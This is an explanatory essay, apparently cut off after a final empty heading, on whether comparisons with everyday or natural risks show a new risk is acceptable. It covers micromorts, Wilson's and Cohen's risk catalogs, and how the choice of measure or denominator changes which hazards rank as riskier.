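# Risk Comparisons and Natural Background Levels as Arguments that a Risk Is Acceptable

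## The argument from comparison and its premises

A risk comparison sets the size of one risk beside the size of another. Companies, regulators and scientists make these comparisons when people worry about a chemical, a power station or some other new hazard, and they often conclude that the new risk is acceptable because people already live with bigger ones.

Suppose the manager of a chemical plant tells its neighbors, at a meeting about the plant's emissions, that breathing the local air for a year is less likely to kill them than the drive they just made to the meeting. If the manager's figures are right, the neighbors have learned something about how big the risk is. It doesn't obviously follow that they should accept the risk, though the manager presumably thinks it does.

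The drive is the comparator here, the familiar or natural risk with which a speaker compares the new one. The argument from comparison is the step from "smaller than the drive" to "acceptable," and it needs premises that the manager has not stated.

### Units of risk

Most comparisons count deaths, so "risk" means the probability that a person dies of the hazard, either within a stated period or from doing something once. The everyday meaning is broader. The psychologist Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, recalls an early finding in risk perception research that experts and laypeople could agree about how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is. One possible reason is that laypeople give more weight to the potential for catastrophe.

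If a person's annual probability of death from a risk is p and the exposure lasts n years, the lifetime probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly n × p when p is small. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, gives the example of a regulation that allows one chance in a million of death for someone who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years. Spread evenly, that is about one chance in 70 million per year. Comparing the plant's lifetime figure with an annual figure for driving therefore makes the plant look about 70 times worse than it should.

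The micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is the handiest unit for single acts because it turns small fractions into whole numbers. *Understanding uncertainty* (Spiegelhalter and Pearson, 2010), an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, credits the unit to Ronald Howard, an engineer who worked on decision theory. The article gives the risk of dying from a general anaesthetic, excluding the risk of the operation, as 1 in 100,000, or 10 micromorts. Running a marathon carries a risk of seven micromorts, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*.

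Loss of life expectancy is the average time by which a hazard shortens the lives of everyone exposed to it. The calculation multiplies the probability of dying from the hazard by the years that a victim loses. If a hazard kills one person in 100,000, and each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the loss is 40 years divided by 100,000, or about three and a half hours. This is an average over one person who loses 40 years and 99,999 who lose nothing. Because the measure gives more weight to deaths among the young, it can rank hazards differently from a count of deaths.

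### Three uses of a comparison

People may compare risks to convey how large a risk is, to set priorities, or to show that a risk is acceptable. *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990) describes the first aim as modest and the arguments for the other two as flawed.

A comparison can convey the size of a risk only if the listener has some sense of how large the comparator is. Few people have any feel for a probability of 0.23 in a million, and a risk whose size they already grasp can help, much as a football field helps people picture an acre. The comparator does not have to be an acceptable risk. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries about 167,000 micromorts, and it would serve as a reference point for very large risks without anyone inferring that anything safer is acceptable. Many comparisons fail to convey even the size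 of a risk because the listener does not know how large the comparator is. Someone who has no idea how dangerous peanut butter is will learn little from hearing that asbestos in a school is less dangerous than peanut butter.

Setting priorities takes more information. A town that knows smoking kills far more of its residents than the plant does still needs to know how many deaths the next million dollars would prevent if spent on scrubbers, and how many if spent on clinics that help people quit. Some analysts do compare risk reductions per dollar, which is a clear improvement on comparing the risks alone. But Fischhoff calls such comparisons more rhetorical than meaningful when nobody can move the money from one program to the other. In this example, the company probably would not have spent its scrubber budget on clinics.

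The manager at the meeting wants the comparison to show that the risk is acceptable. This use has a long history. Slovic and colleagues list several works that recommended comparison as a way to decide which risks to ignore, which to worry about and how much reduction to seek. They include F. D. Sowby's *Radiation and Other Risks*, published in *Health Physics* in 1965, Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee's 1979 catalog of risks, and *Risk*, a lecture that the British scientist Rothschild gave on BBC television in November 1978. *The Listener* printed the transcript of the lecture, and the *Wall Street Journal* reprinted it in May 1979. A *Nature* editorial titled "Rothschild's numerate arrogance" dismissed such comparisons as "the kindergarten of risk". In 1995 Fischhoff placed comparison fourth in a sequence of stages that risk communicators tend to pass through. They first believe that they only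 have to get the numbers right, then that they only have to tell people the numbers, then that they only have to explain them. When that fails, they try to show people that they have accepted similar risks before. In the next stage they try to show people that they are getting a good deal, which brings in benefits for the first time. Fischhoff admits that this history is speculative because no one had documented it systematically, but adds that every year some new industry finds that it has a risk problem and can go through the same stages.

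### The four premises

Fischhoff also gives the argument's usual form: the risks of the technology that we promote are no greater than those of something you do already, so why not accept it? Written out in full, it runs:

1. The new risk has size r.
2. The comparator, measured in the same way, has a size of at least r.
3. People accept the comparator.
4. Any risk no larger than an accepted risk is acceptable.

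Therefore the new risk is acceptable.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises must accept the conclusion. A neighbor who is unmoved by the manager's comparison must therefore think that at least one premise is false.

Slovic and colleagues wrote an example of the argument for a mock trial about asbestos in a school. An expert witness for the company that supplied the asbestos shows the jury a table of lifetime risks, in deaths per million people. The table lists 88,000 for smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 for a daily diet drink with saccharin, and 41 for chest X-rays. It lists 11 for four tablespoons of peanut butter a day, because of aflatoxin, a poison that molds produce, and 4 for living in a brick house, because of radiation. Three years at the school carries a risk of 0.23. The witness points out that the school's risk is a tiny fraction of the risk from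 peanut butter sandwiches, then says they would not be concerned about sending members of their own family there.

The first two premises concern measurement, and both are open to challenge even with a table like this one. A witness for the school challenges premise 1 by objecting that the figure of 0.23 rests on an average reading of 0.001 asbestos fibers per cubic centimeter of air, when repair work could at times push the level much higher. Premise 2 can be challenged on the words "measured in the same way". All the figures are lifetime deaths per million, but the school's figure covers three years of exposure and the brick house's covers perhaps 70. If so, the house carries about 0.06 deaths per million for each year of exposure and the school about 0.08. The school is then slightly worse than the house per year, but nearly 20 times safer on the witness's measure of lifetime deaths. It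 isn't obvious which measure is right. A parent probably cares about the total, since the child will leave after three years, while an official who has to compare buildings might prefer the yearly rate.

Matching the measures can also help the person making the comparison. Suppose the round trip to the plant meeting carries a risk of 0.2 micromorts and the emissions carry 0.1 micromorts a year (both figures are invented). The manager has compared one trip with a whole year of breathing the emissions. A neighbor who makes a similar trip every day takes on 73 micromorts a year from driving, so comparing annual risks makes the plant look far safer relative to driving than the manager's comparison did.

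Premise 3 describes how people behave, and premise 4 treats that behavior as grounds for permitting a risk. Critics reject both, chiefly because people may put up with a risk they never chose, and because they take the risks of driving in order to get somewhere. A defender can answer by weakening premise 4 so that it covers only risks that are alike in every respect except size, which makes it hard to deny. If two risks bring the same benefits to the same people, who have the same choice about them, it would be odd to accept the larger and refuse the smaller, and Fischhoff agrees that people may legitimately seek consistency in what they do. But the argument then needs a further premise, that the plant and the drive are alike in those other respects. The manager has offered no evidence that they are, and a table of death rates doesn't provide any.

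### Accepting options instead of risks

Under Premise 4, a risk's acceptability depends on its size. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instead defines an acceptable risk as the risk that comes with the best available option in a decision. In this view, people accept options rather than risks.

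Under this definition, the anaesthetic's risk of ten micromorts is acceptable to a patient who needs an appendix out and has no better way to get through the operation. The same risk would not be acceptable to someone who had no operation to undergo, and it would stop being acceptable to the patient if a safer anaesthetic worked equally well at no extra cost. Fischhoff makes the same point about driving, the most popular comparator, where there is no level of risk that a driver accepts from driving as such. The same driver may accept additional risk to pass a slow car, and on another night put off the trip home until well after the bars have closed, because waiting is little trouble.

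On this definition, the manager has answered the wrong question. The neighbors, or the regulator, are choosing between running the plant as it is, fitting better controls, moving it and closing it, and each option has its own risks, costs and benefits. Driving to the meeting isn't one of these options. The risk of driving could matter indirectly, for instance if closing the plant meant that hundreds of people had to commute farther, but then it would count as a consequence of closing the plant and not as a standard for judging the plant's risk.

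A single acceptable level of risk would still have practical advantages, which Fischhoff describes fairly even though he argues against setting one. Designers would have a clear target. Regulators could settle the questions of value once, when they set the standard, and leave the monitoring to technical staff. The public could check how well it was being protected without studying the engineering. These advantages may be decisive for a regulator with thousands of emission sources to deal with. But they are reasons for having some number, and don't show that it should be based on the risk of driving or of anything else people already do.

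A court decision about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, led the US Environmental Protection Agency to conclude that it must determine an acceptable risk for each category of emitters. The agency surveyed the health risks that Americans face and the standards that government and independent bodies already used. In 1988 it reported that it could identify no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases and under all regulatory programs. Acceptability, it said, might depend on how certain, severe and reversible the harm was, on whether people took the risk voluntarily and received compensation, and on the advantages and risks of the alternatives. Fischhoff thinks the agency should not have found a fixed level. In his view, if the survey had shown agencies making the same demands of very different technologies, the agencies would have been at fault.

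The definition doesn't specify whose best option counts. Running the plant without new controls may be best for its owners, and perhaps for the national economy, while the family by the fence gets only the fumes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across society, so the plant can pass if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Fischhoff proposes a stricter test, under which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The limit of one in a million at the plant boundary doesn't take into account who benefits. It applies equally to a middle-aged worker who chose a cheap house near the gate to save a commute and to a child whose parents couldn't afford to leave when the plant arrived.

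### When the comparator comes from nature

Many comparators are natural exposures rather than activities. Rock, soil and cosmic rays expose everyone to some radiation, and plants and molds put toxins into food. A natural benchmark is a level of exposure or risk found in nature that someone uses to judge one that people create. It fits awkwardly into the argument above because hardly anyone has decided to accept background radiation. People who appeal to nature may mean either of two things, and they don't always say which.

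People who cite a natural background level may be offering it as evidence. They reason that large populations have lived with this exposure for a very long time without great harm, so a similar amount from a factory will probably do little harm too. Used this way, the benchmark supports premise 1 by helping to show that r is small. The strength of this empirical argument depends on whether anyone would have noticed the harm. A hazard that killed a few people in every million would be very hard to detect among all the other deaths.

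People who cite natural background levels may instead be treating nature as a norm, claiming that no one has grounds to object to an exposure no larger than the one nature already imposes on them, however harmful it is. This version replaces "people accept it" in premise 3 with "nature imposes it", and no measurement of harm can establish the new premise.

We can tell the two apart by supposing scientists found that the natural exposure kills many people. The appeal to evidence would fail, and the comparison would even become a reason to fear the factory. The appeal to a norm would still be possible but much less attractive, since people don't generally think that a natural cause of death justifies an artificial one of the same size. They try to prevent natural deaths too, by vaccinating against diseases and building levees against floods.

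The brick house in the asbestos table allows only one of the readings. The table lists its radiation at four deaths per million, so a witness who relies on that figure has already conceded that the radiation kills people. The house can still help to convey how small 0.23 is. But to show that the asbestos is acceptable, the witness must rely on the norm and defend it separately.

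## Catalogs and ladders of everyday risks

The asbestos witness's table was a small risk catalog, a table that lists the risks of many unrelated hazards in one unit. Fischhoff and colleagues call such a table a risk compendium. Physicists published the two best-known catalogs in 1979, when Americans were arguing about nuclear power. The physicists thought the public was worrying about the wrong things. Teachers, safety trainers and companies have copied from these catalogs ever since.

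### One-in-a-million risks

Most tables list activities and give the risk of each. Wilson (1979), in *Analyzing the daily risks of life*, did the reverse. Richard Wilson, who taught physics at Harvard, fixed the risk at one micromort and worked out how much of each activity it takes to reach it. The method is simple division. If cycling kills one person for every 10 million miles traveled, then ten miles by bicycle carry a risk of one in a million. These are some of his entries:

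| Activity that carries one micromort | Cause of death |
|---|---|
| 1.4 cigarettes | Cancer or heart disease |
| An hour down a coal mine | Black lung |
| Three hours down a coal mine | Accident |
| Ten miles on a bicycle | Accident |
| A jet flight of 1,000 miles | Accident |
| Two months in Denver | Cancer (cosmic rays) |
| 40 tablespoons of peanut butter | Liver cancer (aflatoxin) |
| 100 charcoal-broiled steaks | Cancer (benzopyrene) |
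| Five years at the boundary of a nuclear plant | Cancer (radiation) |
| 150 years within 20 miles of a nuclear plant | Cancer (radiation) |

Nobody lives for 150 years, so the last entry means that each year in the area carries 1/150 of a micromort. The other entries are also easier to compare as yearly rates. At 1.4 cigarettes per micromort, someone who smokes a pack of 20 every day takes on about 14 micromorts daily, or 5,200 a year. Living in Denver adds 6 a year, and living at the plant boundary adds 0.2.

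Reproductions of the table differ on driving. Some give 150 miles per micromort. Others give 300, including *Risks That Increase Probability of Death by One in a Million*, a University of Delaware lecture slide, and a 1988 guide to explaining chemical risks from the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA). A table in Wilson's 1982 book with Edmund Crouch allows a rough check. It lists 240 motor vehicle deaths per million Americans each year, 42 of them pedestrians, which leaves 198 micromorts a year for people inside vehicles. To reach that risk, the average American would have to ride 59,400 miles a year at 300 miles per micromort, or 29,700 at 150. Very few people travel even the shorter distance by car. Unless Wilson had a safer than average kind of driving in mind, both figures therefore seem to understate the risk of driving, though 150 is closer.

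Wilson and Crouch explained the purpose of such tables in a 1987 issue of *Science*. According to *Taking Chances on Risk Assessment*, a commentary on that issue in The Scientist, they argued that risk estimates gain meaning when people see them beside commonplace risks, and they accepted that cultural values also affect the final decision. The commentator agreed with much of this but complained that the article did not clearly separate estimating a risk, which is a scientific task, from evaluating it, which is a social one. In *Regulating Environmental Hazards* (2000), an article for the magazine *Regulation*, Wilson used two more tables of everyday risks to argue that people routinely accept risks far greater than one in a million. He therefore considered it arbitrary for agencies to hold pollutants to that limit.

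### Days of life lost

The other 1979 catalog, *Catalog of risks* (Cohen and Lee, 1979), converts figures on accidents, diseases, jobs, habits, marital status, energy production and much else into days of lost life expectancy.

For someone with 40 years left, one micromort reduces life expectancy by a millionth of 40 years, or about 21 minutes. But most hazards threaten people at every age, so a computer had to add up the losses over a whole lifetime, as Cohen explained in *Risks in Our Society* (1985).

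Smoking a pack a day for a year carries a risk of 5,200 micromorts, which, at 21 minutes of lost life each, shortens life by about 76 days. Over forty years this adds up to roughly 3,000 days, compared with Cohen and Lee's figure of 2,250 for male smokers. Much of the gap probably arises because tobacco tends to kill people late in life, when they have far fewer than 40 years left. The agreement is fairly good given how differently the two catalogs were put together.

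Cohen published an update in 1991 and summarized it in *How To Rank Risks*, an article for the American Council on Science and Health. The table below lists some of his new figures beside the old ones, with years converted to days and rounded.

| Cause | Days lost, 1979 | Days lost, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Being an unmarried man | 3,500 | 1,800 (both sexes) |
| Smoking (men) | 2,250 | 2,400 |
| Heart disease | 2,100 | 1,600 |
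| Being an unmarried woman | 1,600 | 1,800 (both sexes) |
| Cancer | 980 | 1,200 |
| Smoking (women) | 800 | 1,400 |
| Homicide | 90 | 93 |
| Drowning | 41 | 24 |
| Falls | 39 | 28 |
| Natural radiation | 8 | 35 |

The 1991 figure for natural radiation is the sum of 25 days for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and 10 days for other natural sources. Coffee (6 days), all catastrophes combined (3.5 days) and diet drinks (2 days) are further down the 1979 list. Alcoholism, poverty and poor social connections are at the top of the 1991 list. Alcoholism shortens life expectancy by 12 years, and the other two shorten it by 9 years each.

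Cohen and Lee argued that this ordering should, roughly, be society's order of priorities. Cohen still held this view in 1991, when he wrote that a rational society would give little consideration to the risks at the bottom and blamed media coverage for the attention they got. His main example was nuclear power. He estimated that all its releases of radioactivity, including those from accidents, reduced life expectancy by 0.04 days, or just under an hour, and concluded that the public overestimated the risk a thousandfold.

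Priorities also depend on what people can do about each hazard, but the catalog lists most hazards without a remedy. The 1979 version does include a few measures that lengthen life: home smoke alarms (by 10 days), air bags (50 days) and mobile coronary care units (125 days).

### Where the entries come from

Both catalogs put very different kinds of evidence in a single column. Some entries come from counts, such as traffic deaths, which police and coroners record and an analyst only has to divide by the population. *Chapter 01 Tables*, a set of teaching tables from Penn State's engineering faculty, reprints a later list by Wilson and Crouch that has a column for uncertainty, and it gives the annual risk from motor vehicles as accurate to within 10%.

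Even a reliable average can misrepresent the risk in a particular case. According to CMA, speeding home from a party just before dawn is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket, but the entry for driving averages over both. Some figures are also based on very few deaths. In his 2000 tables, Wilson puts a US president's annual risk of death on the job at one in 52, more than 50 times the rate for metal miners. He presumably divided about 210 years of presidents by four assassinations, so one more or one fewer would have changed the figure considerably.

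For entries such as peanut butter, where nobody has counted deaths, scientists look at how many animals or workers exposed to high doses develop cancer. They then extrapolate down to the doses that ordinary people get, usually assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose. These estimates are hard to check. Wilson says in *Regulation* that epidemiologists cannot in practice detect a lifetime risk below about 1.5%. Wilson and Crouch's later list puts the risk of eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day at 8 micromorts a year, or 0.06% over 75 years, which is one twenty-fifth of the smallest risk Wilson says they can detect.

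The same entry shows how much such estimates can change. Wilson's 1979 figure of 40 tablespoons per micromort works out to about 36 micromorts a year for someone who eats four tablespoons a day. The later list gives 8, with an uncertainty of a factor of three, so even the top of its range, 24, is below the figure Wilson published a few years earlier. The list gives an uncertainty of a factor of ten for light drinking and for chloroform in tap water.

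By 2000 Wilson was listing the two kinds of entry under separate headings, one for risks calculated from historical records and one for risks that depend on an uncertain relationship between dose and response. Airline pilots appear under both, with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 from accidents and 1 in 5,000 from cosmic rays. On these figures radiation is twice as dangerous to pilots as accidents, but the radiation risk is estimated from a model rather than from recorded deaths.

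Other entries are correlations. Unmarried men did die younger than married men, but marrying would not necessarily have given a bachelor another 3,500 days. Men who are ill, poor or heavy drinkers may be less likely to marry, and some of them would have died early even if they had married. In the 1991 article, Cohen writes only that having poor social connections "correlates with" a loss of nine years, but the accompanying bar chart ranks this loss among causes of death such as heart disease. The figure of 1,100 days for coal miners has a similar problem. Accidents and lung disease presumably account for much of the loss, but CMA points out that miners may also differ from other people in smoking, diet and access to doctors. Several of the largest figures in the catalog come from correlations, so the problem affects the top of the ranking most.

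The 1979 catalog has two entries for reactor accidents because the experts disagreed. Both assume that all US electricity comes from nuclear power. The loss of life expectancy is 2 days based on estimates by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of the industry, and 0.02 days, or about half an hour, based on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose reactor safety study Norman Rasmussen had directed. There had been far too few accidents to resolve this hundredfold difference by counting them.

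A gap like that matters very little for some comparisons. Motor vehicle accidents shorten life expectancy by 207 days, so even the critics' figure makes reactor accidents about a hundred times less harmful than cars on this measure, and Cohen could fairly say that his point survived the dispute. The gap matters much more in a comparison with natural radiation, at 8 days, because the loss from reactor accidents is then either a quarter of the natural loss or a four-hundredth of it. CMA's guide says that a rough estimate can still be useful when two risks differ by a factor of 10 or 100. But most catalogs print one number for each hazard and no range, so a reader can't tell which entries are that rough.

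Copying makes these tables less reliable, because qualifications tend to drop out and mistakes creep in. The Penn State tables give electrocution an annual risk of 110 micromorts, with an uncertainty of only 5%. Wilson and Crouch's 1982 book gives 5.3 for electrocution and 110 for all home accidents, so someone probably skipped a row when copying. Another table in the Penn State set lists 488 deaths from electric current in the United States in 1997, which is about 2 micromorts per person.

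People also choose which rows to copy. The US Department of Energy's *General Employee Radiological Training* (1998), a handbook for instructors, starts its list with unmarried men, at 3,500 days of lost life expectancy. CMA's version of Cohen and Lee's table leaves out unmarried people and starts with male smokers. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, a teaching page, lists 10 days for a lifetime's exposure to one millisievert of radiation a year. The same table lists 2,250 days for smoking and 1,300 for being 30% overweight, and almost any occupational dose looks small next to those.

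### Risk ladders

A catalog covers many hazards and usually gives one average figure for each. A risk ladder is a chart that shows where a reader's own exposure falls on a vertical scale of exposures or risks. The best-known examples are the US Environmental Protection Agency's radon charts. Radon suits the format because levels vary greatly from house to house, and people can measure their own with a cheap test.

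A radon risk ladder lists radon concentrations from highest to lowest. Beside each concentration, it gives the number of lung cancer deaths to expect among, say, a thousand people who breathe air at that level for life, along with a comparator such as smoking or chest X-rays. A homeowner with a test result finds the nearest level and reads across. The lower rungs show what the risk would be if a contractor reduced the level, so the ladder, unlike a list of unrelated hazards, helps the homeowner decide whether to have the work done. It may also mark an action level, above which the agency advises people to fix the house.

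The designer of a risk ladder has to choose a scale, and everyday risks vary too widely to fit comfortably on an evenly spaced one. Wilson and Crouch's 1982 figures for annual deaths per million include 240 for motor vehicles, 62 for falls, 5.3 for electrocution and 0.5 for lightning. On an evenly spaced ladder 24 centimeters tall, with motor vehicles at the top, falls would be about 6 centimeters from the bottom, electrocution about 5 millimeters, and lightning half a millimeter. A logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the risk by ten, makes all four easy to read. But it also makes a drop from 240 to 24 look no bigger than a drop from 5 to 0.5, although the first is a reduction of 216 deaths per million and the second is a reduction of 4.5.

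Cohen had the same difficulty with his 1991 bar chart. He divided the hazards into three groups and magnified the bars in the middle group 20 times and those in the bottom group 1,000 times. A reader who misses the change of scale will see a bar for bicycle accidents as long as the bar for a major disease. The designer also decides where the ladder starts and stops, which determines whether a given house appears near the top or the bottom. Researchers have tested whether such choices change how worried people feel.

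### Catalogs today

Modern lists of micromorts often show the counts behind each entry. In the United States, 413 people died in 48.6 million parachute jumps between 2000 and 2016, or about 8 micromorts a jump. At one Norwegian cliff, nine people died in 20,850 BASE jumps (parachute jumps from fixed objects) between 1995 and 2005, or about 430 micromorts a jump. The counts let readers see that the Norwegian figure depends on nine deaths. Some lists also break a hazard down by age. A COVID-19 infection in December 2020 carried about 100 micromorts for a 25-year-old and 150,000 for an 85-year-old, so a single average would have misled both.

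The statistician David Spiegelhalter has promoted the microlife as a unit for habits that do their damage slowly. One microlife is half an hour of life expectancy, about a millionth of the 57 years or so that an adult has ahead. It lets people express the effect of a daily habit as time lost or gained per day.

*Converting health risks into loss of life years*, a 2021 catalog, uses records from routine medical screening to estimate the years of life lost to each of 30 risks, so that patients can see which of their problems matters most. Men with diabetes lost 8.9 years, men with protein in their urine lost 9.1, and men with both lost 16.2, slightly less than the sum.

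Better records have not removed the difficulty with unmarried men. *Converting health risks into loss of life years* lists a loss of 5 years for sleeping long hours, 4 to 5 years for low cholesterol, and only 1 year for high cholesterol. Serious illness can make people sleep more and can lower their cholesterol, which may well explain both results. A patient who took the list as a guide to causes would conclude that they should raise their cholesterol.

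## How the measure and the denominator change the order of risks

Premise 2, that the comparator is at least as large as the new risk, can be true on one measure and false on another. Analysts have to choose what to count, such as deaths, injuries or years of life lost, and a denominator, the unit they divide the count by, such as a person, a year, a mile or a ton.

### Coal per ton and per miner

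Coal mining is a well-known example, given in Crouch and Wilson's 1982 book and repeated in Fischhoff's *Risk: A Guide to Controversy* (1989). Compared with 30 years earlier, coal mines had far fewer accidental deaths per ton of coal but slightly more per employee. US records show the same pattern. The counts of miners and deaths below come from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration's table *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, and the tonnages come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*.

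| | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 |
| Deaths | 643 | 260 |
| Coal (million short tons) | 560.4 | 612.7 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 |

Deaths per miner equal deaths per ton multiplied by tons per miner. Deaths per ton fell by 63%, but the average miner's output rose from 1,200 tons in 1950 to about 4,200 in 1970, so deaths per miner rose by about a third.

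That rise depends on the years chosen. From 1951, a bad year, to 1971, a good one, the risk per miner fell by more than a quarter. Comparing the averages for 1949–51 and 1969–71 gives a rise of about 7%, which fits Crouch and Wilson's description better than their table does.

The gap between countries can also differ greatly between the two measures. Mining Monthly's *Chinese mines safer but deaths still mounting* reports an official Chinese figure of 0.374 deaths per million tons for 2012, roughly 20 times the US rate of 0.018 in 2011. The gap per worker was much smaller. Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output* gives 931 deaths for 2014, and World Coal's *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low* gives an estimate of 5.8 million workers. That makes 0.16 deaths per 1,000 workers, against 0.14 in the United States in 2011. The true gap per miner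 is probably wider, because the 5.8 million figure covers the whole coal sector and official counts may miss some deaths.

### Travel per mile, per hour and per trip

Whether flying or driving is riskier also depends on the denominator. On Wilson's 1979 figures, a person takes on one micromort in 1,000 miles by jet or about 150 miles by car, so flying is nearly seven times safer per mile. But a jet covers perhaps 500 miles in an hour, and a car in mixed traffic perhaps 30. Flying therefore carries 0.5 micromorts per hour and driving 0.2, which makes an hour of flying two and a half times as dangerous. The gap is wider per trip, with 1 micromort for a 1,000-mile flight and 0.07 for a ten-mile drive.

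These reversals depend on how much safer flying is per mile. A jet that goes 17 times as fast as a car has to be more than 17 times safer per mile to be safer per hour. If its trips cover 100 times the distance, it has to be more than 100 times safer per mile to be safer per trip. Airlines have become much safer since 1979, so flying may now be safer than driving by all three measures.

Using a rate per mile to estimate the risk of a trip also assumes that risk is proportional to distance. If most of the danger of a flight comes from takeoff and landing, a 200-mile flight is nearly as dangerous as a 2,000-mile one, and the average rate per mile makes short flights look safer than they are.

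### Deaths and years of life

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can reverse the order of two hazards when one kills mostly old people and the other mostly young ones. *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics* (Goldstein and Lee, 2020) compares a hypothetical COVID-19 epidemic that killed a million Americans in 2020 with the opioid overdoses that killed 770,000 between 1999 and 2018. COVID-19 kills more people, but its victims die at an average age of about 80, with 9.6 years left, while overdose victims die at an average age of 42, with 38.8 years left. Multiplying deaths by years left gives 9.6 million years lost to COVID-19 and about 30 million to opioids. Per calendar year, however, COVID-19 is again worse, because the opioid losses were spread over two decades and averaged about 1.5 million years of life a year.

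Whether to count deaths or years of life lost is partly a moral choice, as Fischhoff points out, because counting years gives particular worth to the lives of young people. Vaupel (1976), in *Early Death*, argued for counting years on the grounds that health programs never save lives but only prolong them, so what matters is how long they prolong them and in what condition. Vaupel assumed that quality of life stays constant until 65 and then falls steadily to zero at 90. Deaths before 65 made up 36% of US deaths in 1974 but 83% of the loss on this measure. The evidence for the decline in quality included a survey of some 60 Duke University undergraduates, which Vaupel admitted was a very unrepresentative sample, and people in their eighties might have answered differently.

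### Whom to count, and for how long

At the 1970 rate, a miner would have a 0.18% chance of dying in an accident in one year and about a 7% chance over a 40-year career. A mining company would presumably rather quote the annual figure, and a union the career figure. Switching from annual to lifetime risk can also reverse the order of two hazards, as it did for the asbestos in the school and the radiation in the brick house.

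Counting the whole population instead of the participants makes a much bigger difference. Coal mining accidents in 1970 killed 1,800 of every million miners, but only about 1.3 of every million Americans. Falls killed 62 per million in Crouch and Wilson's 1982 figures. The death rate from coal mining accidents was therefore 29 times the rate from falls when counted per miner, but about a fiftieth of it when counted per American.

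Even among exposed people, an average can hide the higher risk that some of them face. In Wilson's table, a year at the boundary of a nuclear plant carries 30 times the risk of a year within 20 miles of one. *Risks of death in the United States*, a table of environmental hazards, lists 1,470 deaths per million people exposed to benzene from fugitive emissions, such as leaks from equipment, and 39,600 per million exposed to it at work. The figure for radioactive material in uranium mines is 6,300, so benzene ranks above the mines for workplace exposure and below them for fugitive emissions.

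Relative and absolute increases can rank hazards in opposite orders. A chemical that doubles a one-in-a-million risk of death adds one micromort, while one that raises a one-in-a-hundred risk by 1% (from 1% to 1.01%) adds 100.

Analysts also choose how broadly to define each hazard, which can change its rank. Fischhoff observes that lead in the environment may seem worth worrying about even when lead solder in tuna cans does not. In Crouch and Wilson's figures, collisions with pedestrians kill fewer people than falls do, but motor vehicle accidents as a whole, including those collisions, kill nearly four times as many as falls.

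An official could truthfully describe 2025 as a better or a worse year than 2024 for US mine safety, depending on the measure and on when the year starts. Adding coal deaths to those in MSHA's *Metal/Nonmetal Fatalities for 1900 through 2025* gives 28 deaths in calendar year 2024 and 33 in 2025. By fiscal year, MSHA counts 31 in 2024 and 28 in 2025. The U.S. Department of Labor announced that the injury rate reached an all-time low in 2025, at 1.74 per 200,000 hours worked.

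### How large was COVID-19?

Goldstein and Lee wrote that one could make the epidemic's death toll feel overwhelmingly large or seem almost negligible. They worked through several measures of their scenario of a million deaths:

| Measure | Effect of a million deaths |
|---|---|
| Total deaths | More than the 675,000 of the 1918 flu |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 3, against 6.4 in the 1918 flu |
| Annual death rate | Up by a third, from 9.1 to 12.1 per 1,000 |
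| Life expectancy at birth | Down 2.94 years, to about the level of 1995 |
| The population's remaining years of life | Down by 11.7 million out of 14.9 billion, less than one part in 1,000 |

Divided among 330 million Americans, 11.7 million years comes to about 13 days each. The fall in life expectancy from the same deaths is some 80 times larger, because demographers calculate life expectancy at birth as if people would live their whole lives under one year's death rates. A figure for 2020 is therefore calculated as if the epidemic recurred every year, which is why Goldstein and Lee call it misleading.

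The smallest measure has its own weakness, because almost anything that happens in a single year looks minor beside all the years that 330 million people have left to live. The deaths in a normal year, about three million at about ten years of life lost each, account for only 0.2% of those remaining years.

Goldstein and Lee also express the danger as temporary aging. Let R be the epidemic death rate divided by the usual one, and let β measure how steeply death rates climb with each year of age. The epidemic then adds ln(R)/β years to a person's effective age while it lasts. If a million extra people die in three months, when 750,000 would normally die, R is 1.75/0.75. With β at 0.1, the epidemic adds 8.5 years. A 30-year-old then faces the normal risk of someone aged 38.5, and an 80-year-old that of someone aged 88.5. The relative increase is the same for both, but the absolute increase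 is about 150 times larger for the 80-year-old, whose normal risk is that much higher.

Goldstein and Lee compared COVID-19 with earlier epidemics on several measures and concluded that it was an extremely large threat. Using several measures is more defensible than picking whichever one suits the argument.

### Deaths per day and deaths per year

Converting every hazard's yearly death toll to a daily one leaves their true order unchanged, but it can affect how dangerous they seem. In *How to make a risk seem riskier*, Bonner and Newell (2008) gave 48 Australian undergraduates the death tolls from 11 causes and asked them to rate each risk from 0 to 25. The students saw daily figures in one session and yearly figures in another, about a week apart, with the order varied. The figures for cancer were 100 deaths a day and 36,500 a year.

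The average rating was 13.23 for daily figures and 14.53 for yearly ones, and all 11 causes scored higher in the yearly format. The students seem to have reacted to the size of the number without adjusting enough for the period it covered. The effect was modest, and 18 of the 48 students rated the daily figures higher on average. Motor vehicle accidents moved from sixth place in the daily format to fourth in the yearly one, but the effect of the format did not differ significantly between causes, so that change may be due to chance.

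Bonner and Newell also describe a 1997 experiment by Yamagishi. Participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. A company could use the same effect to make its plant seem less risky, without printing a false number, by quoting the plant's deaths per day and the comparator's deaths per year.

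### Reasons to prefer one unit

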